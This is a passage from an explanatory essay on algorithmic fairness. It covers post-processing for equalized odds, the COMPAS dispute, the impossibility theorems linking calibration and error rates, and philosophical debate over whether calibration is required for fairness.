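Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. People with a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, had an 18% risk of default by this measure, though their risk of defaulting on any one new loan was only about 2%. The researchers assumed a lender that breaks even at an 18% risk, which means it loses as much by lending to one defaulter as by refusing about 4.6 people who would not default.

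The lender would earn most by setting a separate profit-maximising threshold for each racial group. A single threshold for everyone would earn 99.3% of that amount, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. Among people who would not default, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people under the single threshold, but an easier time under statistical parity.

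Equalized odds reduced profit more than twice as much as equal opportunity did because the scores were most accurate for white people. Equal opportunity lets a lender use that extra accuracy, but equalized odds requires it to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. This made it slightly harder for reliable people in every group to get a loan. The profits are simulated and depend on the assumed break-even rate, so the order of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages.

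### When correction after training fails

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate of the target from all the features and the group, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds does better than the post-processed one. If the score is nearly that good, the post-processed classifier is nearly optimal. But they recommend post-processing only when a decision-maker can no longer get better features or more data.

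*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed how badly the correction can go when it starts from a score that is not ideal. In its first example, with the adjustable number ε set to 0.1 and loans as the setting, half of all applicants default. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, so nearly everyone in one group defaults and nearly everyone in the other repays. One further feature, say a record of missed payments, matches the outcome 80% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, group and missed payments are unrelated.

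The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores missed payments. When group membership and missed payments disagree, group membership is right 69% of the time, so the classifier refuses everyone in one group and misjudges 10% of applicants. Its decisions reveal only each person's group, so post-processing can equalize the error rates only by treating both groups identically. The resulting decisions are no better than coin tosses, and the error rises to 50%. A classifier that used only missed payments would satisfy equalized odds exactly with an error of 20%.

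The model lost useful information when it reduced its estimates to yes or no. Its estimates of default risk are 97% or 69% in the riskier group and 31% or 3% in the safer one, depending on missed payments. With these estimates, the bank could recover the better classifier by setting a threshold between 69% and 97% for the riskier group and between 3% and 31% for the safer one. It is therefore sensible to correct the risk scores rather than the yes-or-no decisions.

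That rule isn't always enough. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limited the model to a linear formula with a single feature. The best such formula again uses only the group, so even its scores don't depend on missed payments. After correction, its average squared error is 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for everyone, while a formula based on missed payments would achieve 0.16. Every model trained on finite data has some such limit, and Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training itself has to take discrimination into account.

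### Learning from a limited sample

Finite data cause a more basic problem, because nobody can confirm that error rates are exactly equal. Suppose a sample contains two defaulters from one group and three from the other. The share refused can be 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second, so the rates match only if the bank treats all the defaulters alike. Woodworth and colleagues therefore ask for a gap of at most α. Their test flags a classifier when the gap in the sample exceeds α/2. It tells a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of α or more, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of records n satisfies

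n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α²p),

where p is the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the loan example that combination is defaulters in group B, who make up 15% of applicants. To detect a gap of 10 points with 95% confidence, about 69,000 records are enough. If the rarest combination made up 5%, the figure would be about 207,000. The formula gives a safe number, and a smaller sample will often do. But small groups really are hard to audit, and halving the gap one wants to detect quadruples the requirement.

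Woodworth and colleagues then propose a two-step procedure that splits the data in half. The first step looks for the most accurate classifier among those whose error rates on the first half nearly match across groups. The second step post-processes that classifier using the other half.

Both steps are necessary. A flexible family of classifiers can match error rates in the training data by luck and still have a wide gap between groups when applied to new people. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this can happen with the first step alone. Post-processing chooses only four numbers (the chance of a positive decision for each combination of group and original decision), so it is unlikely to match error rates only by luck. If the first step leaves a gap of α, closing it adds at most α to the error rate. Limiting the gap with both steps takes about as much data as an auditor needs to detect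 one.

However, for almost any interesting family of classifiers, no algorithm is guaranteed to complete the first step in a practical amount of time. Woodworth and colleagues proved this even for an easier version of the problem, in which the benchmark is the best linear classifier under a convenient measure of loss and small gaps in error rates are allowed. The time required grows exponentially in the worst case, assuming that refuting random K-XOR formulas, a problem in logic, is as hard as theorists believe. In their proof, they construct one group to encode a prediction problem already thought to be intractable, and design the other so that matching its error rates would require solving that problem.

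They avoid this problem by weakening the criterion. "Equalized correlations" replaces full independence with a condition on second moments (variances and covariances). The score's correlation with the group must equal its correlation with the target multiplied by the target's correlation with the group. In the loan example, the score correlates at 0.41 with default, and default correlates at 0.20 with group membership. The score's correlation with the group should therefore be about 0.08, but it is 0.5.

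For a linear formula, this is a single linear constraint, which a computer can handle easily. Unlike in the earlier examples, correcting the best linear formula after training loses nothing here. When all the quantities are jointly normal, the weaker criterion is equivalent to equalized odds. Default is a yes-or-no outcome and cannot follow a normal distribution, so a lender could satisfy equalized correlations and still have unequal error rates.

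### Changing the data or the training

According to Hardt and colleagues, Zemel and colleagues (2013) had already tried intervening at an earlier stage, by learning a representation of the data that is independent of the protected attribute but keeps as much other information as possible. Any classifier that uses only such a representation satisfies statistical parity, but it may still violate equalized odds, which also depends on the target.

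Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the constraint into training without requiring a special kind of model. Their algorithm works in rounds. Suppose the current classifier refuses too many reliable applicants in group A. The algorithm raises the penalty for each such refusal, retrains the model, then checks the rates again and adjusts the penalties. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds, and its error on the training data is close to the lowest possible under the constraint.

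This does not contradict the hardness result, because Agarwal and colleagues assume that an ordinary training algorithm can find the best classifier in each round, which is computationally hard in the worst case. Their method handles statistical parity and equalized odds but not calibration, which is measured among people grouped by the classifier's own output.

A practical advantage is that the finished classifier doesn't need to know anyone's group, whereas post-processing does. That requirement is awkward in lending. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) point out in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that American credit card companies may not ask applicants about race, but have to show that their decisions do not discriminate. Their solution lets each person give a deliberately unreliable answer. With two groups and a typical privacy setting, people state their true group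 with probability 73% and the other group otherwise. The lender can't be sure of anyone's group, but it knows how often the answers are false and can use this to work out the rates for the true groups.

It has to make that calculation because, if the two groups are equally common among people who would repay, a true gap of 20 points in their refusal rates would look like a gap of about 9 between the reported groups. Mozannar and colleagues use Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm for the first of Woodworth and colleagues' two steps and a modified form of post-processing for the second.

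### What do the constraints cost in accuracy?

The most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness condition can't be more accurate than the best classifier overall, so some loss of accuracy is normal. Recent measurements of this loss range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes a method that brought the gap between groups close to zero and was only about 1% less accurate than the best alternatives. On the COMPAS data, its accuracy was within 0.003 of the best method's.

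The loss of accuracy also depends on the level at which the groups become equal. An experiment in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) fixed the share of positive predictions in every group, instead of only requiring the shares to match. About 46% of the people had the outcome being predicted. Fixing the share at 50% gave slightly better accuracy than ordinary statistical parity, but 90% was so restrictive that the classifier made the same prediction for everyone.

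In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used post-processing tool to eight prediction tasks from seven independent data sources. On records of law students taking the bar exam, the tool reduced the gap in statistical parity by 96 to 97% for all three types of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for the third. On the COMPAS and census data, no model lost more than 3.5 points. These figures probably overstate how much accuracy is lost to the fairness constraint, as Narla acknowledges, because the tool also changed what the models were optimising. The original models used a standard threshold, while the corrected ones aimed for equally good performance on people with and without the outcome.

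Sometimes the correction didn't even narrow the gap. It reduced the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. Most of the failures in the first set came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and for one model these eight people raised the equalized odds gap from 30 points to 100. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data not used to train the model, as Woodworth and colleagues' second step also requires.

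One of the apparent successes is questionable. A model of consumer loans flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as future defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Correction made the two rates almost equal, but the model went from flagging fewer than 4% of borrowers to flagging about 40% at every income level, although only 20% actually defaulted. Poorer borrowers were therefore far more likely to be flagged than before.

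Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that even a large measured loss may not be real. They used a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method on the COMPAS data. Statistical parity reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. Equalized odds reduced it from 73.8% to 69.2% for Black defendants and raised it slightly for the others. The loss for Black defendants was much smaller under equalized odds (4.6 points) than under statistical parity (23.5 points), although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the two sets of results equivalent.

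These percentages seem to measure how well the models reproduced COMPAS's own division into high and low risk, because the main data set does not record rearrests. The study's counts from a follow-up data set that does record them give somewhat different results. Measured against rearrest, statistical parity reduced accuracy for Black defendants from 72.6% to 59.4%, while equalized odds reduced it only from 74.6% to 74.2%. The parity model equalized the groups by classing almost everyone as low risk, flagging 23 of 1,244 defendants, compared with 300 before. The equalized odds model did not have equal error rates for rearrest, since it flagged 49% of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested and 28% of the other rearrested defendants.

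Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue mainly that rearrest is the wrong standard. Police arrest Black people more readily, and a rearrest may be for something as minor as drug possession, whereas courts mostly want to know about violent crime. A model that predicts rearrest less well could therefore predict dangerousness just as well. This is possible, but the study has no data on actual offending to show it.

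The parity model flagged 204 fewer Black defendants than the original, and police later rearrested 143 of that difference. For the parity model to match the original's accuracy, at least 41 of the 143 must not have committed an offence of the relevant kind. That is quite likely if only violent crime counts. But when an outcome is rare, a model that flags nobody is also accurate, so accuracy is a poor way to judge either model.

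Zou and Khern-am-nuai's earlier study of mortgage applications, which the 2026 article summarises, raises the same issue. A constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 points. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants. However, the target was whether lenders had approved each application, not whether the borrower repaid. If those lenders had rejected Black applicants who would have repaid, some of the lost accuracy came from no longer repeating those mistakes.

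## Why can calibration and equal error rates not hold together?

Correcting the bank's decisions equalized its error rates, but refused applicants in the two groups no longer had the same risk of default. The dispute over COMPAS led several researchers to ask whether a better method could keep both kinds of equality. They proved that no method can unless the predictions are perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

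### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, without using race as an input. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) compared the scores the county gave in 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

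| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Rearrested among those with a score of 5 or more | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a score of 5 or more. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that about the same share of flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend. This condition is known as predictive parity. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists chose statistics that ignore the difference in base rates. Chouldechova (2017)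 recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that other researchers found about the same rate of rearrest in both groups at each score from 1 to 10. This is calibration in a looser sense, since the scores are ranks and not probabilities.

Some critics thought the journalists' cutoff was too low and preferred to count only scores of 8 or more. At that cutoff, ProPublica still found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a score of 5 or more were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

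*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious problem. The journalists had dropped people with less than two years of records unless they had already reoffended, so the data contained too many reoffenders. The paper puts the true two-year reoffending rate for all defendants at 36.2%, not 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend and the second only among those who did. But it does affect the developer's preferred statistic, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, which falls from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stay the same.

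### The theorem and its proof

Error rates are defined for yes-or-no decisions, so Kleinberg and colleagues needed a version for scores. They required the average score of people who will have the target outcome to be the same in each group ("balance for the positive class"), and likewise the average score of people who won't ("balance for the negative class"). They proved that a score can satisfy both conditions and calibration within groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

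The proof is short. Take a group with base rate p, and let x be the average score of its members without the outcome and y the average score of those with it. The average score of the whole group is then (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this average equal to p, because among the people with score r a fraction r have the outcome, so the scores in the group add up to the number of people who have it. Therefore

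(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Now suppose that two groups share the same x and y. If x is not 0, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), which allows only one value of the base rate p, so the groups have the same base rate. If their base rates differ, x must be 0, and the equation then requires y to be 1. Everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

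In the loan example, reliable applicants have an average score of 0.44 in group A and 0.26 in group B, while defaulters average 0.56 and 0.40. Better data would narrow these gaps but not close them. If the bank improved its predictions until reliable applicants averaged 0.1 in both groups, calibration would still put the defaulters' average at 0.90 in group A and 0.77 in group B.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group would default. The bank can't tell applicants in group A apart, so it scores them all 0.5. In group B it can identify one half with a 90% risk and another with a 10% risk, and it scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but applicants who would repay average 0.5 in group A and 0.18 in group B. The bank could remove the difference by scoring everyone in group B 0.5 too, but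 that would discard what it knows about them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that deciding whether a more informative solution exists is NP-complete if people with identical features must get identical scores. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for such problems.

### The conflict in yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova reached the same conflict through an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

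FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting the flags in a group of N people. The classifier correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. In the loan example, PPV is 60% in both groups. The equation gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 60% for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.5 = 14.3% for group B, which matches the table.

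If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. In Broward County, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so equal PPVs and false negative rates would have made the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, though the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this difference. Once the PPVs were equal, unequal base rates made some disparity in error rates unavoidable, but they did not by themselves determine the disparity COMPAS produced.

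*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) adds a third kind of measure to the conflict, the number of positive predictions for each actual positive. The bank refuses 1.5 people for every defaulter in group A and 0.83 in group B. When base rates differ, a classifier that is neither perfect nor trivial can equalize only one of this ratio, the error rates and the predictive values.

### What the theorem leaves open

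The proof holds however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same constraint as an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that reports a probability of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or give non-carriers of one sex higher average scores than non-carriers of the other, or do the same for carriers.

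The proof also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, but Chouldechova warns that they miss a lot of crime. According to FBI figures, the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and that the police catch 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would then be 51% and 39%, exactly as in Broward County. The theorem would rule out a score that met all three fairness criteria for predicting rearrest, but not one that met all three for predicting reoffending. However, nobody could use the available records to check whether a score met the criteria for reoffending.

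Ben Green and Lily Hu objected in 2018 to the name "impossibility of fairness", arguing that to infer such an impossibility from a clash of statistics is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The theorem concerns three equations, and showing that fairness requires all three takes a further argument. Green (2021) adds in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the impossibility arises because analysts study a decision procedure in isolation. For instance, a court could respond to a high risk of missed hearings by offering transport instead of detention, and unequal error rates would then do much less harm.

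The objection is correct about what the mathematics proves, but it helps less if someone believes that people are owed both equal error rates and equally meaningful scores. For that person, the theorem implies that a decision-maker will wrong somebody whenever predictions are imperfect and base rates are unequal. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to give up or weaken one of the criteria, or change those conditions.

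### Tolerating small gaps

Nobody needs the rates to match to the last decimal place. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also proved an approximate theorem, in which each condition may fail by a factor of up to ε. Either the base rates must then lie within f(ε) of each other, or people with the outcome must average at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in Broward County differ by 12 points, so a score that met all three conditions within 1% would have to give reoffenders an average score of almost 0.9, which is far beyond what COMPAS can do. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for COMPAS or the bank.

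That doesn't make a 5% tolerance easy to meet, because the theorem's limit is loose. The averages used in the proof give a tighter limit for the loan example. To satisfy all three conditions within 5%, reliable applicants would have to average no more than about 0.12 and defaulters at least about 0.8. In group A, they average 0.44 and 0.56.

The constraint is less strict when the criteria apply only to decisions at a single cutoff. Chouldechova considers a case where both groups have a PPV of 59%. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would then mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. But if the PPVs may differ a little, a fairly wide range of error rates is possible.

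In the Broward County data, the random adjustments that Hardt and colleagues proposed could bring both error rates to about 38% in each group, but the PPV would then be 63% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants. A smaller adjustment would leave false positive rates of 35% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, false negative rates of 44% for both, and PPVs of 63% and 55%. To make this adjustment, the court would randomly choose 22% of the flagged Black defendants to reclassify as low risk and 8% of the low-risk white defendants to flag. It would make about 180 more mistakes among 6,150 people. The gaps in the false positive and false negative rates would shrink from about 20 points each to 5 and 0, while the gap in PPV would grow from 4 points to 8.

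So the conflict between Northpointe's statistic and the journalists' is real but could be much milder than it was. Someone who regards eight points as a small difference could say that this adjusted classifier comes close to satisfying everyone, though a defendant whom the court flagged at random because he was white would probably disagree.

### Matching the groups, or asking less of the scores

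In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes applying the criteria to matched groups, whose members are alike in the relevant respects. Matching removes the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer applies. In the loan example, one could match applicants by score, keeping 250 high scorers and 250 low scorers from each group. With the bank's decisions unchanged, both groups then have a base rate of 40%, a false positive rate of 33% and a false negative rate of 25%, so the bank passes every test.

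It passes because the comparison leaves out 500 high scorers from group A and 500 low scorers from group B, who account for the whole disparity. This is reasonable if the scores are a legitimate basis for refusing credit and the only worry is that the bank treats equal scores unequally, but not if the worry is that past discrimination raised group A's scores. Whether it is reasonable therefore depends largely on which respects count as relevant, and the designer of a similarity metric has to answer almost the same question.

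Philosophers have also looked for a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds, but the first attempts failed. In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed Base Rate Tracking, which allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate as long as the difference is the same in every group. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this change does not remove the conflict. If c is the shared difference, the equation in the proof becomes (1 − p)x + py = p + c. This holds at two values of p only if y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, y must be 1 and x must be 0, so prediction is again perfect.

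Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found a weakening of calibration that can hold together with equal error rates. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to be no lower than the lowest score in the group and no higher than the highest. If 40% of a group reoffends and nobody in it scores below 0.5, the scores overstate the risk of the group as a whole, and Spanning fails. In one of their examples, one of the three members of the first group and two of the three members of the second have the outcome. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone without it scores 1/3. The base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 are both within the range of scores, so Spanning holds, and people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups.

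That score is not calibrated, since everyone who scores 2/3 has the outcome. It is also an unusual case, because it separates people with the outcome from people without it perfectly. Nielsen and Stewart give another example with a yes-or-no classifier that does make mistakes, but Spanning is a very weak condition there. When the only scores are 0 and 1, any base rate lies between them, so a classifier satisfies Spanning if each group includes at least one person it flags and one it doesn't.

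Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and easy to satisfy deliberately, but answer that it is only one necessary condition, and that handing out 0s and 1s without knowing the outcomes cannot also guarantee equalized odds. This is strictly true, but a bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy Spanning and, with enough applicants, come very close to equal error rates. The two criteria together therefore don't ensure that a score carries any information, and that assurance was a large part of calibration's appeal.

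Eva (2024), in *Spanning and Spacing*, made the related criticism that Spanning can hold even when a few members of a group score below the base rate and all the others score far above it. Eva's alternative, Spacing, limits the difference between a group's base rate and its average score to some threshold t. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, reply that Eva gives no way to choose t. If t is 0, Spacing implies Base Rate Tracking and again conflicts with equalized odds. If t is larger, Spacing permits a score that overstates every group's risk by t, the kind of error Spanning was meant to catch. They add that one could require both Spanning and Spacing. Eva's example still shows how little Spanning preserves, since Spanning constrains only the highest and lowest scores in a group.

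### Making the base rates equal

The theorem's other exception is equal base rates, and differences in base rates are not inevitable. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, therefore argues that collective efforts could achieve both kinds of fairness over time by removing the inequalities that feed into local decisions. A model for one town or employer may also deal with groups whose base rates are already close, even when national rates are far apart.

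Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, welcome the argument but think it settles little. They point out that almost any ideal is attainable in a small enough domain, and that a model covering more people might do more for fairness overall despite unequal base rates. Some inequalities also matter more than others, so a difference in base rates between men and women deserves attention that a difference between people with large and small feet does not. They conclude that only moral analysis of the particular case can determine which gaps to close and what to do in the meantime.

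Sahlgren's point is still useful because it identifies unequal base rates as something a society can work on. If group A defaults more often because earlier lenders shut it out, rebuilding its savings would do more than any change to the threshold. But the bank has to decide on this year's applications with this year's base rates. Even if the base rates were equal, the bank would also need equally good information about both groups to meet both criteria, as the example with scores of 0.5 showed.

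### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Abandoning calibration does not end the conflicts either. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a classifier can satisfy both of these criteria only if the base rates are equal or its decisions are random. Write TPR for the true positive rate. The share of a whole group that the classifier flags is

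FPR + p(TPR − FPR).

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. If the base rate p differs between the groups, the shares selected from each can match only when TPR equals FPR, so that the decision is unrelated to the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay their mortgages on time. A bank that shortlists 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group satisfies both criteria, but it identifies repayers no better than random selection would.

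Many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity to check for discrimination because it does not require a record of who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, recommend that anyone who relies on statistical parity first find out whether the base rates differ.

The formula also gives the gap between the groups' refusal rates under equalized odds, which is the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. After the correction in the loan example, the gap is 20 points × 0.227, or about 4.5 points, down from 50. It is small because the corrected classifier is poor at telling defaulters from repayers. With perfect predictions, it would be the full 20 points. Better prediction therefore brings equal error rates closer to calibration but further from statistical parity.

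## Is calibration a requirement of fairness?

Calibration and equal error rates usually conflict, so it matters whether fairness requires both. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that fairness requires at most calibration. He lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature and describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair but violates all of them except calibration.

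### Coins and rooms

In Hedden's example, people are randomly given coins and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use room assignments, and no other method is more likely to be right. Hedden concludes that the predictor is fair, and in particular that it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

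Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
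| Heads among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor satisfies calibration within groups but violates every other criterion on Hedden's list, including statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Of the 12 people who score 0.75, 9 get heads, and the other three scores match the rates of heads just as closely. The gaps between the rooms appear because the coins in room B are closer to even and therefore harder to predict. The impossibility theorem doesn't explain these gaps, because the base rates are equal.

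A condition is necessary for fairness only if every fair predictor satisfies it. So if this predictor is fair, none of the ten conditions it violates is necessary.

One could object that predictions about coins are too trivial to be unfair. Hedden answers that even if someone attached prizes to the predictions, nobody would be treated worse because of their room. He also offers a version without coins, which randomly assigns loan applicants to two rooms and uses any calibrated predictor of default. Depending on who ends up where, the predictor may violate the same ten criteria, but it still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. With thousands of applicants, though, the rooms would have nearly the same mix of risks, so the violations would usually be tiny.

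A single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness, and Hedden doesn't claim much more than that. He accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for instance because they may show that a predictor relies on proxies for group membership.

### The case for calibration

The coin example gives no positive support to calibration, because its scores are the true chances and so were bound to be calibrated. Hedden's separate reason for valuing calibration is that a score should have the same value as evidence whoever receives it. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, compares using a miscalibrated score to setting the wrong decision threshold. Suppose that among people who scored 0.6, 70% of those in group A defaulted but only 50% of those in group B. A bank that refused everyone with that score would be holding group B to a stricter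 standard.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) accepts that calibration makes a score mean the same thing in each group, but thinks this mainly concerns what a decision-maker should believe, and that fairness also depends on what they do. Hedden suspects that fairness may require only that people with the same score default at the same rate in each group, and that whether that rate matches the score is a matter of accuracy.

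Calibration can also require a predictor to take group membership into account. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. Only scores based on the room are then calibrated. He is inclined to keep calibration and give up blindness to groups. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto describe a real case. In the COMPAS data, women reoffend less often than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

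Even if calibration is necessary for fairness, it isn't sufficient. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel pointed out in 2018 that a lender can redline with a calibrated score by ignoring most of what it knows about applicants. Suppose 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B live in the north of a city, and the numbers are reversed in the south. According to the lender's records, half the applicants in the north have a 60% risk of default and half have a 20% risk. In the south, a tenth have a 60% risk and the rest have a 20% risk. Within each area, these proportions are the same for both groups.

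The bank scores applicants by address alone, giving everyone in the north 0.4 and everyone in the south 0.24. Both groups default at these rates in each area, so the scores are calibrated within groups. With a cutoff of 0.3, the bank refuses 90% of group A and 10% of group B. If it used its records, it would refuse 46% and 14%, respectively. The policy turns away 450 members of group A whose risk is only 20%, and at the earlier prices it reduces the bank's expected profit from $140,000 to $60,000. A lender hostile to group A might accept that loss, and its scores would still pass a test of calibration by group. In the abstract of a talk reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel calls calibration "generally desirable" but says that it "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

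### People are not coins

Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi replied to Hedden in a paper that Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. They object that the label on a coin describes that particular coin, while a bank predicts what an applicant will do from data on other people who resemble her. They think this difference matters morally, so a condition that is unnecessary for the first kind of prediction may still be necessary for the second.

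Hedden's version with loan applicants answers part of this objection, because its predictor was also trained on other people. But the rooms in that version don't affect anyone's life, whereas race affects what features people have and how well a model trained mainly on people of other races fits them. Di Bello and Gong, whom Stewart (2024) quotes in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly argue that unequal performance may be innocent when scores track everyone's true risk and unfair when they don't. The coin example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it can't show that COMPAS's were innocent, since nobody knows the defendants' true risks.

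Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, ask instead whom a miscalibrated score would harm. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which they take to mean treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, when this leaves the group worse off or comes from hostility or a belief that its members are inferior.

In their main example of unfair miscalibration, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the probability that they will enjoy a film. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the probability is above 0.5. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone with calibrated scores gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. The service gives calibrated scores to women but not to men, so Bob and other men watch some films they will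 probably dislike and skip others they would have enjoyed. Equal error rates wouldn't solve the problem, because the bad recommendations could still be worse for men. If men have a true probability of 0.1 of enjoying the films wrongly recommended to them, and women 0.4, a man loses 0.8 on average from each one and a woman only 0.2.

In the other example, a judge uses a "high risk" label to decide on parole. The label is right more often for one sex than for the other, but the two sexes have equal error rates. Loi and Heitz assume the only harm is refusing parole to someone who would not have reoffended. They conclude neither sex is worse off, so the miscalibration is not unfair.

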